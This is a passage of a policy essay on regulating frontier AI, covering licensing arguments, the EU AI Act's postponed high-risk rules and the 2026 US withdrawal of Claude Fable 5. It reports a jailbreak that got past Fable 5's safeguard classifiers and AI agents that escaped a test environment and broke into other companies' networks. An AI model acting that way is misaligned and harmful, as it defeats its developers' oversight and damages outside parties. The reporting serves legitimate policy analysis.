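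Lyons argues that a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. He asks how an official could certify a model as safe if its own developers cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models state confidently. The example is weak, because hallucinations are common enough to count, like a drug's side effects. The argument works better for rare disasters and hidden objectives, which current tests can easily miss. A regulator could reduce the false assurance by stating exactly what it tested, and the FDA also approves drugs with known risks. But some people will always read approval as a promise of safety, so any licence will have this problem as long as the tests are poor.

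Poor tests are also a reason to refuse approval, so they do not by themselves justify letting companies release models without a licence. Lyons would rely on companies to restrain themselves, as one did by holding back Mythos, and on lawsuits from which the industry can learn which practices cause harm. But one company's decision about one model is little evidence of what its competitors would do. Lawsuits, like van de Poel's compensation, come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

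Castro's objection about foreign competitors also applies to any national licence. American companies would have to comply while foreign ones kept releasing open-weight models. Doctors, pharmacies and insurers help drug regulators by mostly refusing to deal in unapproved medicines, but AI regulators have no similar help when a user downloads a model. A national licence, like a national prohibition, therefore helps most while the country that requires it is ahead in AI.

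Licensing also gives officials power over companies, and Castro fears they will use it for political ends. He suggests that Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government had been able to hold up every new model the company made. Carpenter and Ezell regard a company's wish to stay on good terms with its regulator as a strength of drug approval, because it encourages careful testing. But the same wish could discourage a company from criticising the government. Published standards and a right of appeal would limit such abuse, but someone would still have to judge how safe a model must be.

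Castro adds that AI models resemble publications, which American law does not generally allow the government to approve in advance. Malgieri and Pasquale compare a licence to the permit a city may require for a parade, which regulates how people express themselves but not what they say. The comparison is more convincing for facial recognition than for a chatbot, whose output is text.

### Objections to a badly designed licence

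Compliance costs favour established companies, which can afford them more easily than startups can. Lyons notes that economists were not very surprised when Altman asked Congress for licensing in 2023. Peltzman's estimate of the loss from weaker competition suggests that the effect is real in medicine, though smaller than the loss from drugs that never reached the market. In AI, a licence required only for models that a handful of rich companies can afford to train would exclude few startups, but one that also covered every modified version could exclude thousands. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval may even work best in an industry with few firms, because a regulator can watch them all. A government that wants both effective licensing and many competitors may therefore have to accept less of one.

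The length of the delay also depends partly on how the approval system is designed. Castro warns that aviation authorities take five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, while AI companies develop models in months. Any check before release takes time, but a regulator with enough staff takes less. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* estimates that these laws benefited producers by $11–13 billion and consumers by $5–19 billion. Malgieri and Pasquale propose similar fees for AI, although a regulator that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

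A legal deadline would also limit delay, but the law must then specify what happens if the regulator misses it. If products are approved by default, as drugs were before 1962, an overworked agency will let some through unexamined. If they are refused by default, one stubborn official can block a whole class of products, as apparently happened with heart drugs. A mistaken approval is easier to correct for a chatbot that its developer can switch off. For a model whose weights the developer is about to publish, refusal by default is safer because the regulator can still approve the release later.

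## The EU AI Act and its postponed rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, like American drug law, requires checks before sale, but its duties begin in stages. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the company does the checks itself, without needing an official's approval. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but these checks are not yet compulsory. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, six days before the first of them were due to begin.

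The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk systems are either AI for sensitive uses in eight listed areas, such as hiring, education and credit, or AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes. The Act imposes no duties on other systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, cites an estimate from the time of the original proposal that these make up 85% of AI systems. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules.

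### How a company assesses its own system

Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is one of the high-risk uses named in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law. Once the rules apply, a company that wants to sell such software must have a system for managing its risks, train it on suitable data, make it keep logs and allow people to oversee it. The company must then complete a *conformity assessment*, which means demonstrating that the software meets these requirements. For hiring software it does this alone, in three steps set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, a copy of the legal text:

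1. It verifies that its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures and responsibilities, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the software's technical documentation to judge whether the software complies.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the software, and its plan for monitoring the software after sale, match the documentation.

The company also registers the software in an EU database and writes instructions for the employers who will use it. It can sell the software without waiting for the authorities to respond, much as American drugs could go on sale before 1962 if the FDA raised no objection in time.

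The company bears the burden of proof in that it must produce evidence before it sells anything. But it also judges that evidence itself, and it has an interest in passing. Self-assessment is still useful because it creates documents that an authority can demand later. If a company has made a false written claim about its training data, the authority can punish it more easily than if it had never had to write anything.

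The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of such a system may assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards or similar EU specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority checks it. AI built into a regulated product goes through that product's existing procedure, which may involve an outside assessor. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

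A company may decide that its system in a listed area poses no significant risk. The company must then record its reasons before sale and register the system. Authorities can overrule the decision and fine a company that used this exemption to evade the rules, according to a Commission presentation to national governments reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

Carpenter and Ezell doubted that drug-style approval would suit AI, partly because AI systems keep changing. The Act partly addresses this problem by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This exemption works for a hiring tool that updates its scores every month by a fixed method. It helps less with a general-purpose model, because developers often cannot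 predict what the next round of training will change.

### The original and amended dates

The European Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table compares the original dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, with the dates the Commission published after the amendment.

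| Rules | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the first eight practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | No change, except that generative systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
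| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in operation per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems: listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems: AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement therefore affects hiring tools and medical devices much more than frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, including risk management for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment took little protection away from people who worry mainly about irreversible catastrophe, and more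 from job applicants and borrowers.

Transparency duties also began on time. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made it. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but still had to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot from August. The four-month extension applied only to the duty to mark AI-generated content, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

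The new ban shows that the same lawmakers could also tighten the Act quickly. According to the official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company can break the ban without intending its system to make such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks adequate safeguards against them.

### Systems already on the market

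The high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, this exemption covers the "type and model" of a system, so a company that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling copies of the same design without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but the exemption has no end date for other systems.

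Suppose two companies make software that ranks job applicants. One launches its program, Alder, in March 2027, and the other launches its program, Birch, in March 2028. Both programs were trained on past hiring decisions, and both give lower scores to people with employment gaps, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. The figures below are also invented.

Birch's maker has to look for such problems before launch. It must check its training data, assess the risks and ensure that a recruiter can overrule the ranking. The company could still miss the bias or play it down, since no outsider has to approve its assessment. But an authority that receives complaints can ask what the company tested and fine it if the answer is inadequate. A rejected applicant may also have a right under the Act to an explanation of the decision.

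Alder's maker has none of these duties before or after December 2027, and can still sell the same program to a new employer in 2032. An applicant whom Alder ranks badly has no right to an explanation under the Act and must rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. Those laws apply to both programs, but applicants must first suspect discrimination and then find evidence of it, and Alder's maker need not have kept the records that would help. The Commission's overview calls existing law insufficient for the problems AI brings and gives unexplained hiring decisions as an example.

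Because of the exemption, the effects of the postponement can also outlast its sixteen months. Under the original timetable, only systems sold before 2 August 2026 would have been exempt, so Alder would have needed an assessment. Moving the deadline also exempted systems launched between the old and new deadlines, for as long as their design stays the same. If Alder ranks 300,000 applicants a year, it will rank 225,000 before the rules begin. If it then stays on sale unchanged for five more years, it will rank another 1.5 million without having been assessed.

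The exemption may also discourage improvements. Alder's maker could correct the bias by retraining the program on better data, but if that counts as a significant change, the company must meet all the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither the article on existing systems nor the preamble gives an example of a significant change, so a cautious company may leave a known fault alone. But companies change most software often, and a vendor that replaces the model inside its product will probably lose the exemption. Employers may also prefer a product that has passed an assessment. Alder, which goes five years without a change, is therefore a bad case and may not be typical.

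A fair argument for some exemption is that a company that sold a lawful product did nothing wrong, and an employer that bought it may have built its procedures around it. This justifies exempting copies already in use for a further few years. It is a much weaker reason to allow new sales of an unassessed product after the deadline, when a competitor must assess an identical one. Lawmakers set a final date for systems used by public authorities and could have set one for private employers too.

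The bans have no such exemption. If Alder also inferred employees' emotions from video calls, it would be unlawful no matter when its maker had launched it, unless it did so for medical or safety reasons.

### Whether technical standards had to come first

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready on time. A *harmonised standard* is a detailed specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that they published the first standard, on quality management,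 that month and were still working on the rest.

The case for waiting is that the Act's requirements are general. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, but it doesn't specify whether, for example, one recruiter glancing at a list of names is enough. Without a standard, each company has to decide for itself, and an authority may later disagree. Large companies can pay lawyers to reduce that risk, but small ones may drop the product. According to the preamble, applying the rules before standards, guidance and authorities are in place would raise costs by more than the original date could justify.

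However, the standards are voluntary, so a company can comply without them, though at greater cost and with less certainty. In December 2025, national governments asked the Commission what would happen if the standards were still not ready by the end of 2027. The Commission reminded them that the standards are voluntary and said it was preparing guidelines to fill the gap. For biometric systems, the Act already requires an outside assessment when standards are missing, so lawmakers had an alternative to postponement, at least where enough assessors existed.

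Delays in appointing national authorities are a weaker reason for postponing the rules. Member states were supposed to appoint them by August 2025, so governments were partly citing their own failure. The European Commission also mentioned delays in appointing the bodies that assess products, but a company that sells hiring software does its own assessment. A company can also check its training data without a national authority in place, although the lack of one makes it harder to catch companies that break the rules.

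Lawmakers could instead have started the duties on time and delayed the fines, as South Korea did with its AI law. Companies that complied would then have paid costs that others could avoid without penalty. But applicants would have had some protection, and the rule for existing systems would have kept its original deadline. A grace period for fines is therefore better for the people these systems affect than a later start, provided that most companies comply before enforcement begins.

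The Commission had originally proposed that the rules for listed uses begin six months after it confirmed that adequate standards or guidelines were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Under the final law, the rules begin on that date even if the standards are ready sooner. Companies therefore know when they must comply, but people affected by AI lose the chance of earlier protection.

Under both versions, the rules begin in December 2027 even if no standard is ready and nobody takes a decision, which is a sensible default. Lawmakers would have to pass another amendment to prevent this. But they have done so once, and companies that spent money preparing for August 2026 saw competitors rewarded for waiting. Some may wait next time, which would make a second postponement easier to justify because fewer companies would be ready.

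### Competitiveness and the objections from both sides

Politicians and companies also wanted the delay for economic reasons. German chancellor Friedrich Merz argued that too much regulation was holding back AI in industry, and large technology companies lobbied for simpler rules and more time, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article by public policy scholar Philip Haynes for the European research project ALFIE. Some civil society organisations called the result a retreat from hard-won consumer and human rights.

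There is little evidence that the Act will drive innovation away. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked European specialists in AI policy whether the EU's approach would hinder innovation and push companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere. Of the 22 participants in that round of the study, 46% thought this unlikely or very unlikely, 36% were neutral and 19% thought it likely or very likely.

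The survey is weak evidence in either direction. The researchers invited 203 people, and 29 took part across both rounds. Only two of the 22 in the first round worked in industry, and the 19% who expected harm were about four people. The survey took place in mid-2024, before any of the Act's duties applied, so the answers were informed guesses about the future. Still, it suggests that the economic case for delay was far from obvious to people who study the subject, though a panel of investors might well have answered differently.

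The same survey casts some doubt on the Act's method. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, which in the question's wording included technical standards and conformity assessments. The panel gave more weight to enforcement resources than to any other way of keeping the law effective as AI changes. The Commission estimated in December 2025 that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, would need 53 more full-time staff for the additional systems it was about to oversee. Without them, the office may leave most companies' assessments unread.

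Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, objects to the amendment from the other direction. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, postponing an unreasonable requirement from August 2026 to December 2027 does not make it more reasonable.

Raposo is mostly right about hiring software from a large company, since the main requirements have hardly changed. The changes are larger for other companies. Small mid-caps, the EU's term for firms somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones, can now use the simplified documentation previously reserved for those smaller firms. The Commission expected its proposal to extend such benefits to another 8,250 companies. The Commission can also limit the Act's requirements for a product if other safety law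 already protects people equally well, and most of the rules for AI in machinery will move into the law on machinery. The delay could also reduce costs if the remaining standards arrive in time and are usable.

Raposo and the civil society critics want opposite things, but their complaints are compatible. The sixteen-month delay leaves applicants unprotected, and it won't improve the rules unless someone uses the time to revise them. If legislators thought the requirements were excessive, they could have reduced them and kept the original date. But they would have had to decide openly which protections to give up, which is politically harder than changing a deadline.

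### Regulatory sandboxes

The Act also allows a company to test a system under supervision before the system fully complies. In a *regulatory sandbox*, a company and a public authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before sale, with safeguards for the people involved. The plan can include tests in real conditions. Data protection authorities take part if the system uses personal data, as a hiring tool does.

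Suppose a third company is developing a hiring tool called Cedar. It agrees with the authority that five employers will run Cedar for three months while their recruiters make decisions as usual, without seeing its rankings. The company and the authority then compare Cedar's rankings with the recruiters' decisions. If Cedar gives low scores to mothers whom the recruiters invited to an interview, the company can correct this before it completes its conformity assessment, and nobody has lost a job because of the fault. This is close to what van de Poel asks of an experiment on society.

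Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, under a testing plan and with safeguards such as the informed consent that Mollen described. The amendment extended this option, previously limited to the listed uses, to AI in many regulated products. It also allows the AI Office to run an EU-wide sandbox for systems built on their maker's own general-purpose model and systems that are part of very large online platforms. Small companies have priority in this sandbox.

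The timetable makes the national sandboxes less useful than they could be. Countries now have until August 2027 to open one, four months before the rules for listed uses begin, so a company in a country that opens its sandbox late would have little time for a trial like Cedar's. Until December 2027, the company can also skip the sandbox and sell its tool without any assessment, then keep selling it under the exemption for existing systems. Companies that already intend to comply and want an authority's advice are the most likely to join.

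The experts in Ojanen and colleagues' study ranked sandboxes last of six ways to keep the Act effective as the technology changes. Some doubted that sandboxes, which offer startups supervised trials and advice but not infrastructure, would achieve much when modern AI needs so much data and computing power that a few large companies dominate the market.

A trial with five employers can also miss effects of scale. If most employers in a country bought the same tool, an applicant with an unusual career might receive the same low score everywhere and never get an interview. Someone has to check for this after the tool is widely used. The Act will require the makers of Birch and Cedar to monitor their products after sale, but not the maker of Alder.

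## Voluntary review in the United States and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

European Union law requires checks, although lawmakers have postponed many of them. The United States has no federal law that requires a check before a company releases an AI model. Instead, President Trump set up a voluntary review by executive order in June 2026. Ten days later, his administration used export law to restrict two models that people were already using.

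### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave officials 60 days to design a review of models that are unusually good at finding or exploiting flaws in software. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes this process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides in consultation with others which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
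2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The order does not specify what happens if the government concludes that a model is dangerous. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered merely because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

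Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, a term the order never defines. Press reports often described the period as a review before public release. The order also doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have the model to themselves, so if the developer agreed, a model could stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely.

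Under one clause, this part of the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but the clause does not limit the powers officials already have under other laws. Another clause, standard in such orders, provides that the order gives no one a right to enforce it against the government in court.

### The draft that Trump dropped in May

Trump had planned to sign a similar order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the signing a few hours before. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, had spoken to him since the previous evening. One source called the order "just something doomers wanted". The industry was divided, and OpenAI supported the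 draft, according to Semafor.

The draft already contained the clause against mandatory licensing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two versions nearly identical but notes one important change, which cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Neither side was satisfied. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that a voluntary order would do almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer, who advocates permissionless innovation, wrote of a "continuing fiction of ‘voluntarism’" and expected officials to use the process to gain control over developers.

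### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It released Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive security work, much as it had restricted an earlier Mythos model. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

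Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped test these safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and that a day of hurried exchanges followed. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

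At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

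*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

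### What each side said about the danger

The letter cited national security without giving details. Sacks later gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" operable, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government then used export controls as a last resort.

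Anthropic describes a much smaller problem. It says the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weakest.

If these results are right, the withdrawal kept almost nothing from attackers, because they could have used models that were still being sold. The results come from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, but it named the models, so others can check the claim more easily. Anthropic also reports that government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

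The government could answer that the particular flaws mattered less than the weakness in the safeguards. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5 behind those safeguards, so one successful bypass is a reason to expect others, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. This is a serious reason for caution with any such model, but it applied equally on 9 June. It also does not explain an order about foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

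### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the public. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

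Axios reported that the government had approved the 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. Approving each customer would give the government much more power than receiving a list. OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the release at the government's request, but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

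The administration agreed to a wider launch after more testing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had its own reasons for a phased release, since benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model, and a preview can show whether safeguards stop misuse without obstructing ordinary work. The phased release fits van de Poel's advice to expand in steps, but a private negotiation hardly counts as the democratic approval he also requires.

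### Whether this was a licence in practice

Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and argues that companies can expect retaliation if they refuse a supposedly voluntary review. He opposes an agency like the FDA for AI, but thinks the present practice may be worse. The FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, under powers Congress has defined, and companies can contest its decisions. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over evidence it had received only verbally.

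In August five Democratic senators made many of the same complaints in a letter, published in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They asked the administration what standards it uses, which laws it relies on, how a company can answer the evidence or appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Unlike Londoño, the senators want serious federal action against dangerous models, so shared hostility to regulation does not by itself explain why they agree with him about procedure.

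The charge is literally true for Fable 5, because the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. OpenAI received no such letter for GPT-5.6 and could lawfully have refused. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing is consistent with that view, but OpenAI had supported the May draft and had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before Anthropic received the letter, so it might have accepted some delay without a threat.

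Anthropic argues that every frontier model has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one such jailbreak justifies a recall would halt nearly all releases. The government has not said that this is its rule, but it has not published a different one, so developers do not know what they have to fix.

Without published reasons, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. These facts do not prove retaliation. Amazon's role is also ambiguous, because it competes with Anthropic in selling AI but is also one of its major investors. Honest officials currently have little with which to rebut the suspicion of retaliation,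 and written reasons would help them.

The senators add that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They note that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but this is weak evidence because share prices move for many reasons. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, provides more direct evidence. It reports that a Japanese lab advertised its new model as free from "the risk of export controls".

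### The case for discretion

Some discretion is hard to avoid when a threat is new. Legislators cannot list dangers nobody has seen yet, and a fixed threshold may be outdated within months. Publishing a benchmark would let developers train their models to score just below the threshold, and publishing a jailbreak would show attackers how to use it. An "is informed" letter is also faster than ordinary federal rulemaking because it does not require notice and public comment. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

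These are good reasons for the government to keep some evidence secret and to act quickly at first, but they do not justify keeping secret who decides, by what standard and for how long. The senators asked for a public answer, with a classified annex if necessary. A court or an independent panel could also examine secret evidence in private and publish its conclusion.

Some members of Congress have introduced bills to replace the present practice. Rasser proposes an emergency procedure run by a new agency that Congress would create. The agency would have 72 hours to check a report of an acute threat. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days, and the order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify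 an emergency order. Under this procedure, Fable 5 could have stayed available while Anthropic fixed the problem, if the agency had accepted the company's description of it.

Seventy-two hours is very short for judging a frontier model. Rasser answers that the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had from a pre-release review. This assumes the agency has enough staff, and the government's existing testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about 30 people. Letting orders lapse also makes the public bear the risk of official delay, because a dangerous model would return if the agency could not finish in time. This may be acceptable for a model on a company's own servers, since the agency could issue a new order if new evidence appeared.

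### An export law used to recall a product

The legal basis for the June letter is doubtful. Export law covers goods and technology that leave the country. It also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model, since the Commerce Department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

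The government could reply that a user can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. An expert can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat handing over that version as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government, because some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might be controlled information. That argument would support restricting particular answers more easily than banning all foreign users.

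One regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

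### The five questions applied

The table compares the order as written with what happened to the two models.

| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which act does the gate cover? | Release to trusted partners | Foreign nationals' access after launch | Release to the public |
| Who decides? | The NSA on which models are covered, the developer on release | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, with the administration's agreement |
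| Who bears the burden of proof? | Nobody | Anthropic, after the letter | OpenAI, in practice |
| What happens if nobody decides? | The developer may release the model | The model stays off | The model stays in limited preview |
| Can anyone reverse the decision? | Yes, unless the developer publishes the weights | Yes | Yes |

The biggest change was in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the order, a developer may still release its model, and submitting it for review is voluntary. After the letter, Fable 5 would have stayed unavailable until officials acted, and they had no public deadline. The letter also affected internal deployment, because Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. Rozenshtein warns that such a restriction could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

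### Deploying first and correcting later

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is good evidence that a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. The case also supports the claim that use reveals faults that tests miss, since Amazon found a bypass that thousands of hours of testing had not prevented. But Amazon was already one of Anthropic's security partners, so a preview limited to such partners might have revealed the same fault before the public had the model. The episode therefore supports phased access more than an immediate launch to everyone.

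The correction was quick but indiscriminate. It cut off American users, whom the order did not target, and took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to protect their systems. Although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, these organisations waited two weeks to regain access to Mythos 5, and partners outside the first American group waited longer.

The withdrawal also came only three days after launch, when customers could still go back to older models. Even so, Legion told the court that losing access threatened its survival. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some companies' software might switch to the latest model automatically, leaving them dependent on it without having chosen to be. After a year of use, the same order would have done far more damage, and officials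 might have hesitated to issue it.

### The review since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. The next day it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the framework, according to Fortune (2026). The administration decided not to publish it. Only participating companies may see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Smaller labs have objected. A lab that does not know the threshold cannot plan for a review or judge whether its larger competitors are getting better terms.

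On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, and the halt in publication deprived the public of an existing source of evidence just as the new review began.

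The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models the NSA has examined, whether it has objected to any, or whether developers have changed a model because of its findings. If a model comes out without a public dispute, the review may have worked, or the company may have accepted undisclosed demands. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept such systems on "institutional faith" and calls for evidence that others can verify.

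More openness would not help with harm that occurs before the review begins. The senators noted in their letter that in July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network. This happened before the stage at which the order invites a developer to share a model with trusted partners.

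## The White House accord and the licensing bills in Congress

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The Trump administration, which already had a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, responded with a second voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Members of Congress responded with bills that would make review compulsory, including one that would create a federal licence for advanced models.

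### What the companies promised

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump signed the accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September. Despite its title, the accord concerns AI in general. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluation and independent board-level supervision. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the companies would develop "robust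 internal controls".

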